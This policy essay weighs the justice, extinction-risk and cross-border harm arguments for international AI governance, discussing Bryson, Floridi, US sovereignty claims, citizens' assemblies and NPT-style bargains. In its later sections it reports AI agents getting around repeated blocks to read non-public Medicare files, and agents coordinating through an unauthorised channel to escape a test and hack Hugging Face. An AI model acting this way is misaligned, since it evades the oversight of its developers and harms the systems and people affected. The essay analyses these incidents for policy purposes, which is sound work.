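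One reply is to look for a universal ethical minimum. The theologian Hans Küng proposed one based on dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace. Coeckelbergh seems more attracted to the ethical pluralism of the information ethicists Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, who look for common ground through dialogue between cultures instead of fixing it beforehand. Coeckelbergh also draws on the American philosopher John Dewey's idea that ethics is a kind of experiment. Nobody has much experience of living with AI, so countries may learn more by comparing several approaches than by starting from one.

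In practice, that might mean shared minimum standards with room for interpretation. Parents in every culture want a nurse to recognise a dangerous infection, but they may disagree about whether a grandfather should see a patient's diagnosis. A treaty could require companies to test chatbots in the languages patients speak and let each country set its own rules on medical records.

Coeckelbergh insists that cultural difference is no excuse for rejecting a global ethics. But governments negotiate the treaties, and a government that spies on its critics can describe the spying as a local preference for harmony. A treaty that is open to interpretation allows this defense. Pluralism makes agreement easier by requiring less of each government, but it may require too little to protect some of the people who most need protection.

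### The value of many jurisdictions

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, thinks legal diversity is worth protecting. In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, a response to a draft report by the UN's advisory body on AI, she argues that AI is a set of engineering techniques and digital services, so there can be no single answer to how the world should govern it. In her view, different laws make societies more resilient and inventive, and a country can use firewalls to keep out services that its own law forbids. She therefore sees global consensus on many of the report's values as an unnecessary violation of sovereignty. She also fears that the largest companies want a global jurisdiction that resembles the one where they became too powerful.

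Bryson does not oppose redistribution. She suggests that the UN first separate what needs near-global agreement, such as a wealth tax, from what cooperation only makes easier, such as technical standards for transparency. She objects that much of the justice case treats general problems as AI problems. Monopolies and social prejudice existed long before chatbots, and governments can't solve them for AI alone.

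This is a strong objection to a fund restricted to AI. A health ministry short of doctors might reasonably prefer money for salaries to credits for computing power. The objection is less convincing when applied to influence over AI companies, because cash would not help the ministry find out how the chatbot performs in the national language or make the company fix any problems.

Firewalls also work best for countries whose customers a company doesn't want to lose. Bryson expects companies to ignore very small markets, which she thinks will push countries to harmonise their laws in groups. The country with the clinics might well do better in such a group. Until it finds one, it can still block the chatbot, but that would leave its nurses without one.

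### Floridi and the crying wolf effect

Another critic, Luciano Floridi (2026), thinks there is already too much AI governance of the wrong kind. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, he compares declarations of principle to banknotes. If a central bank prints more money while the economy produces no more goods, each note buys less. Each new declaration likewise counts for less when nobody can enforce it. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and 88 countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi Declaration in 2026, but neither contained any means of enforcement.

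In Floridi's version of the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the warnings are always true, but people stop responding because they have learned that nobody acts on them. Much of the public assumes that someone is in charge. Campaigners know this is wrong, but they spend their limited time drafting principles, which governments then point to when campaigners demand binding law. Poor people and poor countries lose most from this false sense of security because they have the fewest other ways to protect themselves.

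Floridi says that unlawful welfare systems operated in countries that had adopted AI ethics principles, and mentions Robodebt in Australia, which wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting fraud. These are poor examples because both systems came before the principles. Robodebt began in 2015 and the Dutch government gave SyRI its legal basis in 2014, but Australia published its AI ethics principles only in 2019, the year the OECD adopted the principles that both countries endorsed. The cases show that principles didn't stop systems already in use, but not that the principles made anyone less vigilant when those systems began.

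He doesn't reject all soft law. Some of it is "iterative", meaning that it leads step by step to binding rules, as decades of non-binding frameworks led to the EU's data protection law. The rest is "substitutive" and takes the place of such rules. Floridi gives four signs of the iterative kind:

- a sunset clause or a date for review
- a timetable for a binding agreement
- specific duties for named actors
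- some monitoring or reporting

A text with none of these features is almost certainly substitutive. The resolution that created the UN's panel and Dialogue schedules a review for 2027, but it sets no timetable for a treaty and doesn't require developers to report anything. It gives the panel and the co-chairs specific tasks without requiring any state or company to change its conduct. Floridi credits the panel with bringing together knowledge from different fields, but criticises it for having no power to make decisions or impose penalties.

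He says his theory would be wrong if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. The Council of Europe's AI convention may be a counterexample, since it is a binding treaty that opened for signature in 2024 after years of declarations. But it lets each government choose how to apply its principles to private companies, so it is only a modest success for soft law.

Coeckelbergh suggests starting with soft law, but Floridi's argument should make a negotiator wary of that approach. Floridi's remedy, though, is stronger governance, through bodies with a clear mandate and credible consequences for breaking the rules. He allows that national regulators who recognise one another's decisions might provide these without a single world agency.

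### The US government's argument from sovereignty

The American government objects to the stronger governance that Floridi wants. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that fears of losing control of AI do not justify halting its development or creating new international bodies to restrain it. He added that the United States wants its allies and partners to share in the benefits, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. He did not object to dialogue, but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). President Trump was blunter that week, as shown by the headline of Roytburg (2026), *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

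Other American statements in 2026 explain the reasoning. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled Vice President Vance's effort a year earlier to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI can't lead to a brighter future if bureaucracies control its adoption, and urged countries to build "sovereign AI" on American technology instead. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls this "real AI sovereignty".

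In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg explained what sovereignty means here. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports his view that a country doesn't need to own every layer of the supply chain. What matters is whether it can contribute to future breakthroughs, an ability he calls "innovation sovereignty", and countries gain it through partnerships among free-market economies. Put together, the argument runs:

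1. AI is above all an opportunity, and countries gain most by adopting it quickly.
2. International bureaucracies would slow its adoption.
3. Countries can be sovereign in AI by building on the best technology, which is American.
4. So they should cooperate through trade and partnership and reject global governance.

The first step is somewhat persuasive, because delaying a technology that saves more people than it harms can lead to more deaths. The second step is plausible for an inspectorate that approves every model, but not for a fund that pays for computing power or a panel that writes reports.

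The third step is the weakest. A health ministry that runs American models on American chips can still pass its own laws and keep patients' records at home, but it can do little if its supplier raises the price or the US government restricts exports. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a July 2025 US executive order on AI exports that aims to keep the United States dominant by having the world adopt its technologies, standards and governance models. A country that adopts another's governance model without a vote on it is hardly more sovereign than one that negotiates a treaty.

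States also exercise their sovereignty when they sign treaties, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1923. The American position is strongest as a refusal to be bound without consent, which international law already protects. That principle explains why the United States may stay out of an agreement, but it doesn't give other states a reason to stay out.

### Which objections reach the extinction-risk case

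Nagel's argument does not undermine the extinction-risk case, because a statist can accept every step of that case. Aid and regional law also could not replace wider rules when one developer outside the region could endanger everyone.

Cultural differences are also a smaller obstacle. Few moral traditions would welcome human extinction, so a treaty against it needs less agreement about privacy or dignity. Governments could still disagree about how much risk to accept for the sake of new medicines or economic growth, and a country with a high death rate from curable diseases might accept more.

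Legal diversity loses much of its appeal if one mistake can be fatal everywhere, because no other country would be left to learn from it. Bryson questions whether this danger exists. She told the UN that the need for binding rules is much less disputed than the existential threat, and that governments normally regulate known harms. She accepted that a system might temporarily escape control, but compared this to "flash crashes" on financial markets, which people had quickly resolved. A later incident weakens the comparison. According to a UN panel account reported by the Center on International Cooperation, OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In a flash crash, systems don't coordinate to get around human restrictions, though neither event came close to killing everyone.

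Kratsios rejects the premise more flatly. CSIS reports that in 2025 he called existential risk an "ideological fixation", along with social equity and climate "catastrophism". His argument from sovereignty is much weaker if the danger is real, because sovereignty is a poor defence of conduct that endangers other countries' citizens.

The crying wolf effect applies to both cases. People could learn to ignore warnings of extinction if the warnings are repeated and nothing happens, and a false sense of security is more dangerous when a single undetected violation could cause extinction. But Floridi thinks narrow agreements on catastrophic risk are more feasible than general frameworks, because even rival powers have an interest in survival. The United States and China reached a limited deal on AI incidents in September 2026, which lends his view some support.

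The legitimacy objection is harder to answer for the extinction-risk case than for most versions of the justice case. An inspectorate that could stop a training run would make decisions worth billions of dollars, partly on secret evidence, and everyone on Earth would have a stake in them. Its defenders could say that an emergency excuses a lack of democracy, as when governments postpone elections in wartime. But wars usually have a recognisable end, and few of the proposed treaties include criteria for deciding when this emergency is over.

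## The case for combining justice and extinction risk

One way to join the justice case to the extinction-risk case is to hold regulators and AI companies to the same standard. An inspectorate that could stop a training run would have power over people who never voted for it, but so does a company that starts a dangerous run. Anyone who thinks the inspectorate needs those people's approval should think the company needs it too. Other writers join the two cases by appealing to the interests of poorer countries, or by proposing that countries accept restraint in return for a share of AI's benefits.

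### Extinction as a risk imposed without consent

Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, compares AI to nuclear weapons because in both cases a few people's decisions could affect the whole world. As an argument about justice, the comparison runs:

1. Building frontier AI exposes everyone to some risk of death.
2. A few companies and governments decide how much of that risk to take.
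3. Most of the people exposed have not agreed to it and will receive little of the gain.
4. It is unjust to impose a serious risk of death on people who have not agreed to it and do not share fairly in the gains.
5. So those people are entitled to a lower risk, or to a part in deciding how much risk to take.

Step 1 comes from the extinction-risk case, so the argument fails if the danger isn't real. But even people who think we owe foreigners little can accept its moral premise. Nagel denied that we owe foreigners equality, but he held that we must respect their basic rights, and a statist could hardly allow companies to gamble with foreigners' lives for profit. The argument resembles the one from the right to life, but adds a complaint about who makes the decision. The villagers who use the clinics would have that complaint even if the gamble succeeded and nobody died.

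Step 4 would be absurd without the word "serious". Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and requiring each pedestrian's consent would end driving. Regulators of dangerous industries have had to decide how much risk is too much. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable when an industry imposes it on the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A 1% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the upper limit, while a 0.1% chance is about equal to that limit. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million over the decade could reasonably say that nobody's consent is needed. The British limits may be too lenient for AI, because they cover the risk to one person and don't account for everyone dying together.

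In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on Starr's work and objects that AI developers are setting the acceptable level of risk themselves, when in a democracy that is a matter for public deliberation.

Unequal access to AI's benefits also makes its extinction risk more unjust in one respect. Suppose that over the next decade advanced AI would cut the chance of dying from disease by two percentage points for a person in a rich country and by a tenth of a point for a villager, but has a 1% chance of killing them both. AI would leave the person in the rich country better off and the villager worse off. Sharing the benefits could make the risk less unjust.

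If developing AI required everyone's consent, any one person could veto it, and a veto also puts lives at risk. A patient whose disease AI might have cured did not consent to the delay. Some people will face a risk they didn't choose either way, so justice can require at most a fair way of deciding for everyone.

### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Both promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, argue that this won't stop the race. American companies are racing one another, and they excuse it by pointing to the race between the United States and China.

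Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Tang compare both races to Rousseau's stag hunt, an assurance game in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. The hunters need verification and a witness they all believe before they can trust one another to stay. Evaluators who are brought in by the companies and judge models by the companies' own limits can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a global citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

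An earlier essay by Landemore, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, describes how such a process might work, in three stages:

- AI chatbots, which already reach around a billion people each, ask the public what AI should do and never do, and produce a draft within months.
- People then discuss the draft with one another online.
- Local and national assemblies, with referenda where possible, lead to a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the result.

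The final text would be no more enforceable than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Landemore expects it to gain authority over time and suggests that those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to chips on favourable terms.

Meta and Stanford tried parts of this on a smaller scale in 2022, when they brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into online discussions of harassment in virtual reality. But a consultation through chatbots would miss the billions of people who can't use them. Landemore also acknowledges that the models' values are often more extreme than the average person's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions instead of discarding them.

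A random draw would treat the villagers as fairly as anyone else, though it might not feel that way. In an assembly of 1,000 people, their country of six million would have only about a 53% chance of getting even one member. Ordinary citizens also couldn't inspect a data centre, so the assembly would depend on expert inspectors. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that citizens would be better suited to setting limits in advance that officials must observe in an emergency. Citizens might decide, for example, that no developer may impose a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000. Experts would then have to judge whether a given model exceeds the limit, and at present their estimates are very far apart.

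The assembly might also vote to go faster. Members from countries where many people die of curable diseases could decide that the gamble is worthwhile. Someone who objects only to the lack of consent would have to accept that result, but someone whose main aim is to prevent extinction would not.

### Why poorer countries might care about advanced AI

Most governments have more urgent problems than superintelligence. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, accept this but argue that those same problems make poorer countries more vulnerable to advanced AI. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people, which they thought likely within five to ten years. They expect six kinds of harm:

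- a harsher economy
- more destructive armed conflict
- lasting authoritarian rule
- manipulation on a new scale
- the further subordination of local cultures
- catastrophe from systems that do not act on human values, possibly including extinction

Abungu and colleagues explain the economic danger in most detail. Many poorer countries have grown by selling cheap labour to richer ones. If AI can do telemarketing and IT support, foreign companies may bring that work home and automate it, and better robots could later do the same to factory work. Poorer countries would then lose export income while the profits from automation went to the countries that own the AI. Abungu and colleagues also note that a foreign technology can quickly reach a country that isn't ready for it. In Myanmar, internet access rose from under 1% of the population in 2011 to about 44% in 2020, and online platforms then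 helped to spread hate speech and worsen ethnic violence.

Five of the six harms could occur even if AI never escaped human control. But all six concern systems close to AGI, so this argument from justice, unlike Coeckelbergh's, relies on a forecast about AGI. That forecast looks more plausible now than it did in 2024, though it is less certain that the harms would follow. Cheap AI could also give a poor country medical and engineering expertise that it could never have afforded to train people in.

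Extinction would kill everyone, so of all the harms from AI it sets poor countries apart the least. That may also make it the most useful harm to raise in diplomacy, because a small country that warns of it is also speaking for voters in large countries. Abungu and colleagues urge everyone who cares about the Global South to use whatever influence they have over the development of highly capable AI. One small country has little influence, but Ashby proposes that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group made up mostly of developing countries, take up both existential and nearer-term risks.

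However, the six harms don't all call for the same policy. A government that fears falling behind economically wants better AI soon, while one that fears catastrophe may want the whole world to slow down.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain

A bargain could offer such governments something in return for slowing down. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that security agreements often reward their members, and Scholefield and colleagues suggest that shared AI resources could attract states with no frontier developers. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that many countries join a moratorium while only a few conduct advanced research, with the benefits going to every signatory.

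The best-known precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, which took effect in 1970. It recognises only five nuclear powers, the states that tested a device before 1967. The table compares its main terms with those of a possible AI version.

| The NPT | A possible AI treaty |
|---|---|
| Other members never acquire nuclear weapons | Countries without frontier developers never host an unregulated one |
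| The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material | Inspectors check chips and large data centres |
| Members may use nuclear technology peacefully, and those able to help others do so | Members receive computing power, access to models or a share of revenue |
| The nuclear powers negotiate disarmament in good faith | The United States and China limit their own development |

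*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the NPT leaves the details of inspection to agreements between each country and the IAEA, and suggests that a treaty on superintelligence could do the same. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes AI counterparts to both the IAEA and the NPT.

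The NPT has done fairly well at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Military alliances probably also helped limit the spread, since a country protected by an ally's nuclear weapons has less need of its own.

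Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look for lessons in this history. One lesson comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. On this account, the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and each saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China may not yet see AI that way.

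Even if they did, copying the NPT would restrain the wrong countries first. The treaty was designed mainly to stop new states from getting a weapon that a few already had. The danger from frontier AI comes mostly from the few countries that already have it, so the most relevant clause is the one on the nuclear powers' own restraint. They have kept that promise least well, and all five still have nuclear weapons more than fifty years later.

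AI's benefits are also harder to separate from its dangers than those of nuclear power. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. Even so, India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI has no measure comparable to enrichment. A model that knows enough biology to recognise a rare infection may know enough to help someone make it worse, and people can copy software but not uranium.

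### What countries would receive, and on what terms

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things that rich countries could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. Governments could make access conditional on following safety rules. Under the "Chips for Peace" proposal that Hatz describes, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and penalize countries that stayed out by restricting supplies to them.

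Under such a bargain, even a small, peaceful country's signature is worth buying, but a country with cheap electricity and large data centres has a more valuable signature than one with only village clinics. Such payments could also encourage governments to attract risky developers in order to be paid to stop hosting them.

Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to coerce weaker ones, and Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, stress that rivalry between the United States and China already influences who receives which benefits. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a single UN-centred system that covers both safety and inclusion. It argues that export controls make countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. China has an obvious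 interest in ending the controls, but the argument is plausible because governments seldom trust inspectors who also control their access to computers.

A deeper objection is that if poorer countries are already owed a fair share of AI, rich countries shouldn't attach conditions to providing it. If the villagers have a right to a chatbot that works in their language, their government shouldn't have to sign a treaty to get one. A supporter of the bargain can answer that rich countries rarely provide what they owe unprompted, and that a conditional fund is better than none. That gives a poor country a good reason to take the deal, but it doesn't make the deal just.

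### Agreement on a policy without agreement on the reasons

The parties to such a deal can sign it without settling that dispute. Sunstein (1995) observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that judges often agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about the underlying principle. They offer only as much theory as the decision requires, and when they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more specific. Two judges might agree that an employer unlawfully dismissed a worker, though one cares about liberty and the other about equality.

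Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to people who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers. They recommend such agreements when a dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way. Stix and Maas think that scientists influence policy more when they act together, and cite a community of experts whose shared goals helped produce the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. They contrast this with nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left the field looking hopelessly divided.

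The two diplomats who want an international body to examine frontier models before release can agree, without either converting the other, that developers must give the body access, that it must publish its findings and that companies must pay for the tests. But this agreement does not settle how to divide the tests. If the body can afford twenty per model, the diplomat who fears extinction may want all twenty to look for signs that the model could escape control, while the one who cares about fairness may want some of them to check how the model performs in neglected languages.

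Stix and Maas anticipate this kind of trouble. They call such agreements potentially brittle, because the parties may not know where their agreement ends until a new question divides them. They also regard these agreements as stopgaps, which may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. A badly drafted agreement may settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which everybody can accept because it requires nothing in particular. Their remedy is to agree on specific policies.

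One of their examples has since become harder to agree on. They expected both camps to support more caution about releasing research that others could misuse, one to protect vulnerable people and the other to avoid the open development of dangerous AI. Today many people who want AI's benefits shared fairly also want developers to release more.

### Publishing a frontier model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. A developer who publishes the weights can't take them back. Dennis and colleagues list open models as one way to share access to AI.

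If the model were published, engineers in the country with the village clinics could train it on the national language and keep patients' records within the country. The American company could no longer raise the price or switch off the service. Publication would make the country more independent than any other form of access would, provided it could find the computers to run the model.

The same independence makes publication dangerous if the model is capable enough to help cause a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 groups around the world adapt it, and each has a 0.01% chance of causing one. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%, almost the same as if ten developers each had a 1% chance. Inspectors under a treaty could visit ten developers, but they would have little hope of finding all 1,000 groups.

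*Civic Wave* (2026) mentions a statement that openness makes AI safer and presents it as compatible with "Pacing the Frontier". The statement's supporters include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips on which people would run open models, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Open weights let outside researchers look for faults that a company might miss or hide, but whether that helps enough depends on the threat. Engineers can fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, but nobody can quickly make eight billion people immune to a new virus.

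The two aims are hard to weigh against each other, even with invented numbers. Suppose that 20,000 people a year in the clinics' country catch the dangerous infection, and that a tenth of those whom the chatbot misses die. If local engineers cut its misses from 15% to 5%, they save 200 lives a year. The same improvement across countries with 1.2 billion people would save 40,000 a year. Counting only lives, publishing the model is worthwhile unless it raises the yearly chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 200,000. If the company could save 30,000 of those people by adapting the model in-house and offering a monitored service, publishing it would save only 10,000 more, and the limit would fall to 1 in 800,000. No one can estimate the risk that precisely, so the answer will depend largely on which side has the burden of proof.

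The monitored service may be a good compromise for someone concerned only with the patients' health, but it leaves the country dependent on a foreign company. Lending the weights to regional institutes would reduce that dependence, but if 50 institutes each had a 1% chance of having them stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 40%.

Most sharing doesn't raise this problem. A small model that recognises one infection, an electricity grid and a grant for nurses' salaries can't end humanity. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting at once with such low-risk help. Adan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, also look for ways to widen access without giving up safety. The conflict arises only over the most capable models and what people need to build them, but there it is severe. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could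 lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated so that inspectors can track the hardware. People who argue from justice see that concentration as part of what needs correcting.

An institution that served both aims would need a rule for when they conflict. The IAEA has had two aims since 1957, spreading the peaceful use of nuclear energy and preventing its military use. Its statute limits the first by requiring the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. An AI agency could attach a similar condition to computing power or a monitored service and cut off a country that broke it, but it could not enforce such a condition on people who had already downloaded a model's weights.

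## What each set of reasons can justify

If governments set up an AI agency with both aims, and ten years later nearly everyone agreed that AGI would never come and that humanity had never been at risk, the agency's members could close the department that inspected training runs. They would probably keep the one that collected reports of AI agents breaking into hospital computers.

The need for such reports doesn't obviously depend on equality between countries either. A hospital has a complaint against a foreign attacker who breaks into its computers, however rich or poor either country is. That complaint is part of a third argument, the cross-border harm case, which is an alternative to both the justice case and the extinction-risk case.

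### The cross-border harm case

In outline, the argument runs:

1. People build or use AI in one country in ways that damage people in others.
2. States should not allow serious damage of this kind, and each has an interest in protecting its own people from it.
3. The injured country often can't prevent the damage or obtain redress alone, because the developer and the evidence are abroad.
4. So states should coordinate to prevent, report and compensate for such damage.

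Coeckelbergh makes a similar argument from harm but doesn't separate it from claims about fair shares. Once the argument from harm is separated, the justice case rests only on claims about fair shares and inclusion. Using the wrongness of harm to support both the argument from harm and the justice case would count it twice.

For example, the Norwegian Government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process* cites record losses in Japan in 2025 from AI-assisted fraud, and concludes that Norway can't fight such crime alone. People lose money to this kind of fraud whether or not the software involved is generally intelligent.

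According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), national laws deal badly with this kind of harm partly because companies can move to avoid strict rules (regulatory arbitrage) and some governments are much less able than others to enforce any rules. Tallberg and colleagues add that companies develop AI through processes that already cross borders. But the safety report also lists drawbacks of coordination, including slow negotiations and fewer chances to compare different laws. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests that coordination should extend as far as the harm does. By that standard, Norway and its neighbours could deal with a regional fraud ring themselves, while a model with users in every country would need nearly global rules.

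Step 2 has a long history in law. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The International Court of Justice confirmed in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states (quoted in Institut de Droit International, 2023). The court traces the duty to prevent such damage to due diligence, the care a state must take over what happens on its territory.

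It is less clear that the duty covers software. Costa Rica holds that it extends to non-physical harm done through digital technology. An article in Just Security says only that states "arguably" have to take care when they allow people to develop AI agents on their territory. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, find it uncertain whether any specific rule of this kind exists for cyberspace. The law may be firmer when lives are at stake. Druzin and colleagues cite the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has said that states can be responsible when activities that began on their territory cause significant damage to people abroad. If other courts followed it, the patients in the village clinics would have a better claim against the United States than under a strictly territorial reading of human rights law.

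Even if no such legal duty exists, governments have a moral reason to prevent the harm, and many also have a selfish one. The selfish reason is weakest for countries that cause much more harm abroad than they suffer from abroad. A country upstream has less reason to clean a river than the countries downstream. Similarly, a country that builds most of the world's AI may suffer less from foreign systems than other countries suffer from the systems it builds.

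### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In June 2026 OpenAI's researchers used an internal model to look up public spending on medicine. The model got around repeated blocks, entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave this account in *Press conference* (2026) and said investigators did not believe the model had reached any personal information. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). In July, other OpenAI agents got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

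Australia's complaint does not depend on claims about AGI or equality. Existing systems did this, and Australia, already one of the world's richest countries, would be entitled to an explanation even if it were richer than the United States.

The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence for the extinction-risk case than for the cross-border harm case. It supports the extinction-risk case because the agents coordinated to get around the limits their developer had set. It is weaker evidence for the cross-border harm case because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so American courts could deal with much of the matter if they could decide who was liable. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) describes liability as an untested question. It will probably remain untested for now, because Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue,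 said the company would not take legal action at this time, although he also said that companies should be accountable for such mistakes.

The Medicare breach is less dramatic but better shows why countries might need a common rule. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the reporting delays from documents the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. The company didn't tell the Australian authorities until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox for tips from the public. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

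A duty to report within three days of discovery would have brought the news almost four weeks sooner. It would not have helped OpenAI notice sooner, which would have required better monitoring inside the company, or made officials open their email sooner.

Australia could impose such a duty by itself, and its government plans AI safety legislation in 2027. If the country with the village clinics passed the same law, a company with few customers there might ignore it. That country might also have nobody able to confirm a breach, whereas Services Australia, which runs the portal, has its own security analysts and could ask the national signals agency for help. An international duty to report would therefore help weak countries most, although the argument for it is based on harm rather than equality.

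The harm in June was small, however, and a small harm justifies only a modest institution. Chesterman (2026) argues in *They can book trips and manage work projects* that the law can deal with many of the mistakes AI agents make. He thinks the harder questions begin when delegating a task turns into losing control. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) expects cross-border harms to become more frequent and severe because they arise from the way companies supply AI worldwide, and proposes a global system of compensation and accountability. This forecast may well be right, but an agent reading some spending statistics is weak evidence for it.

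### Six institutions and three sets of reasons

The table shows how far each case supports six institutions that people have proposed.

| Institution | Justice case | Cross-border harm case | Extinction-risk case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building fund | Strong support, including for chips, training and better services | Support for help with detecting and withstanding harm | Support for payments that persuade countries to accept limits |
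| A seat for every country | Strong support, with a vote | Support for a hearing when a country suffers damage | Every possible host must obey the rules, but need not vote on them |
| Labour and data protections | Strong support for a worldwide minimum | Support where data crosses borders or companies move to escape the law | Almost none |
| Incident reporting | Support for sharing the reports with every country | Strong support | Strong support, because near misses are warnings |
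| Mandatory testing | Support for tests in neglected languages | Strong support for tests of known dangers | Strong support for tests of escape and deception |
| Verified limits on training | Little support and some opposition | Support for limits on a few dangerous abilities | Strong support, if the danger is large enough |

Without the last column, which covers AGI and extinction, five of the six institutions still have strong support from at least one other case. The exception is the limits on training.

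What a fund would pay for depends on which reason remains. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that people without internet access, computing power or expertise can't benefit fully from AI, which is a reason to pay for all three. A second reason, given in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, is that helping the least developed regions would make the whole world more resilient to AI's dangers. If the clinics' country asked for $100 million, including $10 million for a team to detect and report attacks, the second reason would justify funding the team but not a better chatbot.

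Concern about harm alone also supports only a limited right to a seat in AI governance. The same framework proposes hearings modelled on the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine one another's human rights records. A country harmed by a foreign AI system would have a strong claim to such a hearing, but someone who cares only about harm has no reason to give a vote to a country that has suffered none.

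The case for labour and data protections depends least on AGI. The Elders name mass surveillance, discrimination and the erosion of civil liberties among the harms that need urgent action. Kenya can pass a law to protect the people who label data there, but companies can avoid it by moving the work to another country, so a common minimum standard across countries would protect these workers better. The extinction-risk case gives almost no support for such a standard, because a model can be just as dangerous when the workers who helped train it are well paid.

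The harm and extinction-risk cases both give good support for testing models, but testing before release would not have prevented either of the 2026 incidents. The model that entered the Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face were already in a test. Anyone who cites these incidents should also want rules about how companies use models internally and how securely they test them.

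Some limits on training can be justified without appealing to extinction risk. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued at the UN Security Council in September that AI gives more people access to expert knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be an enormous cross-border harm, and a model far short of AGI could help someone start it. That danger could justify a ban on training models to design pathogens. It would justify a cap on all large training runs only if developers had no other way to keep such knowledge out of a model or away from its users, and whether they have one is still an open technical question.

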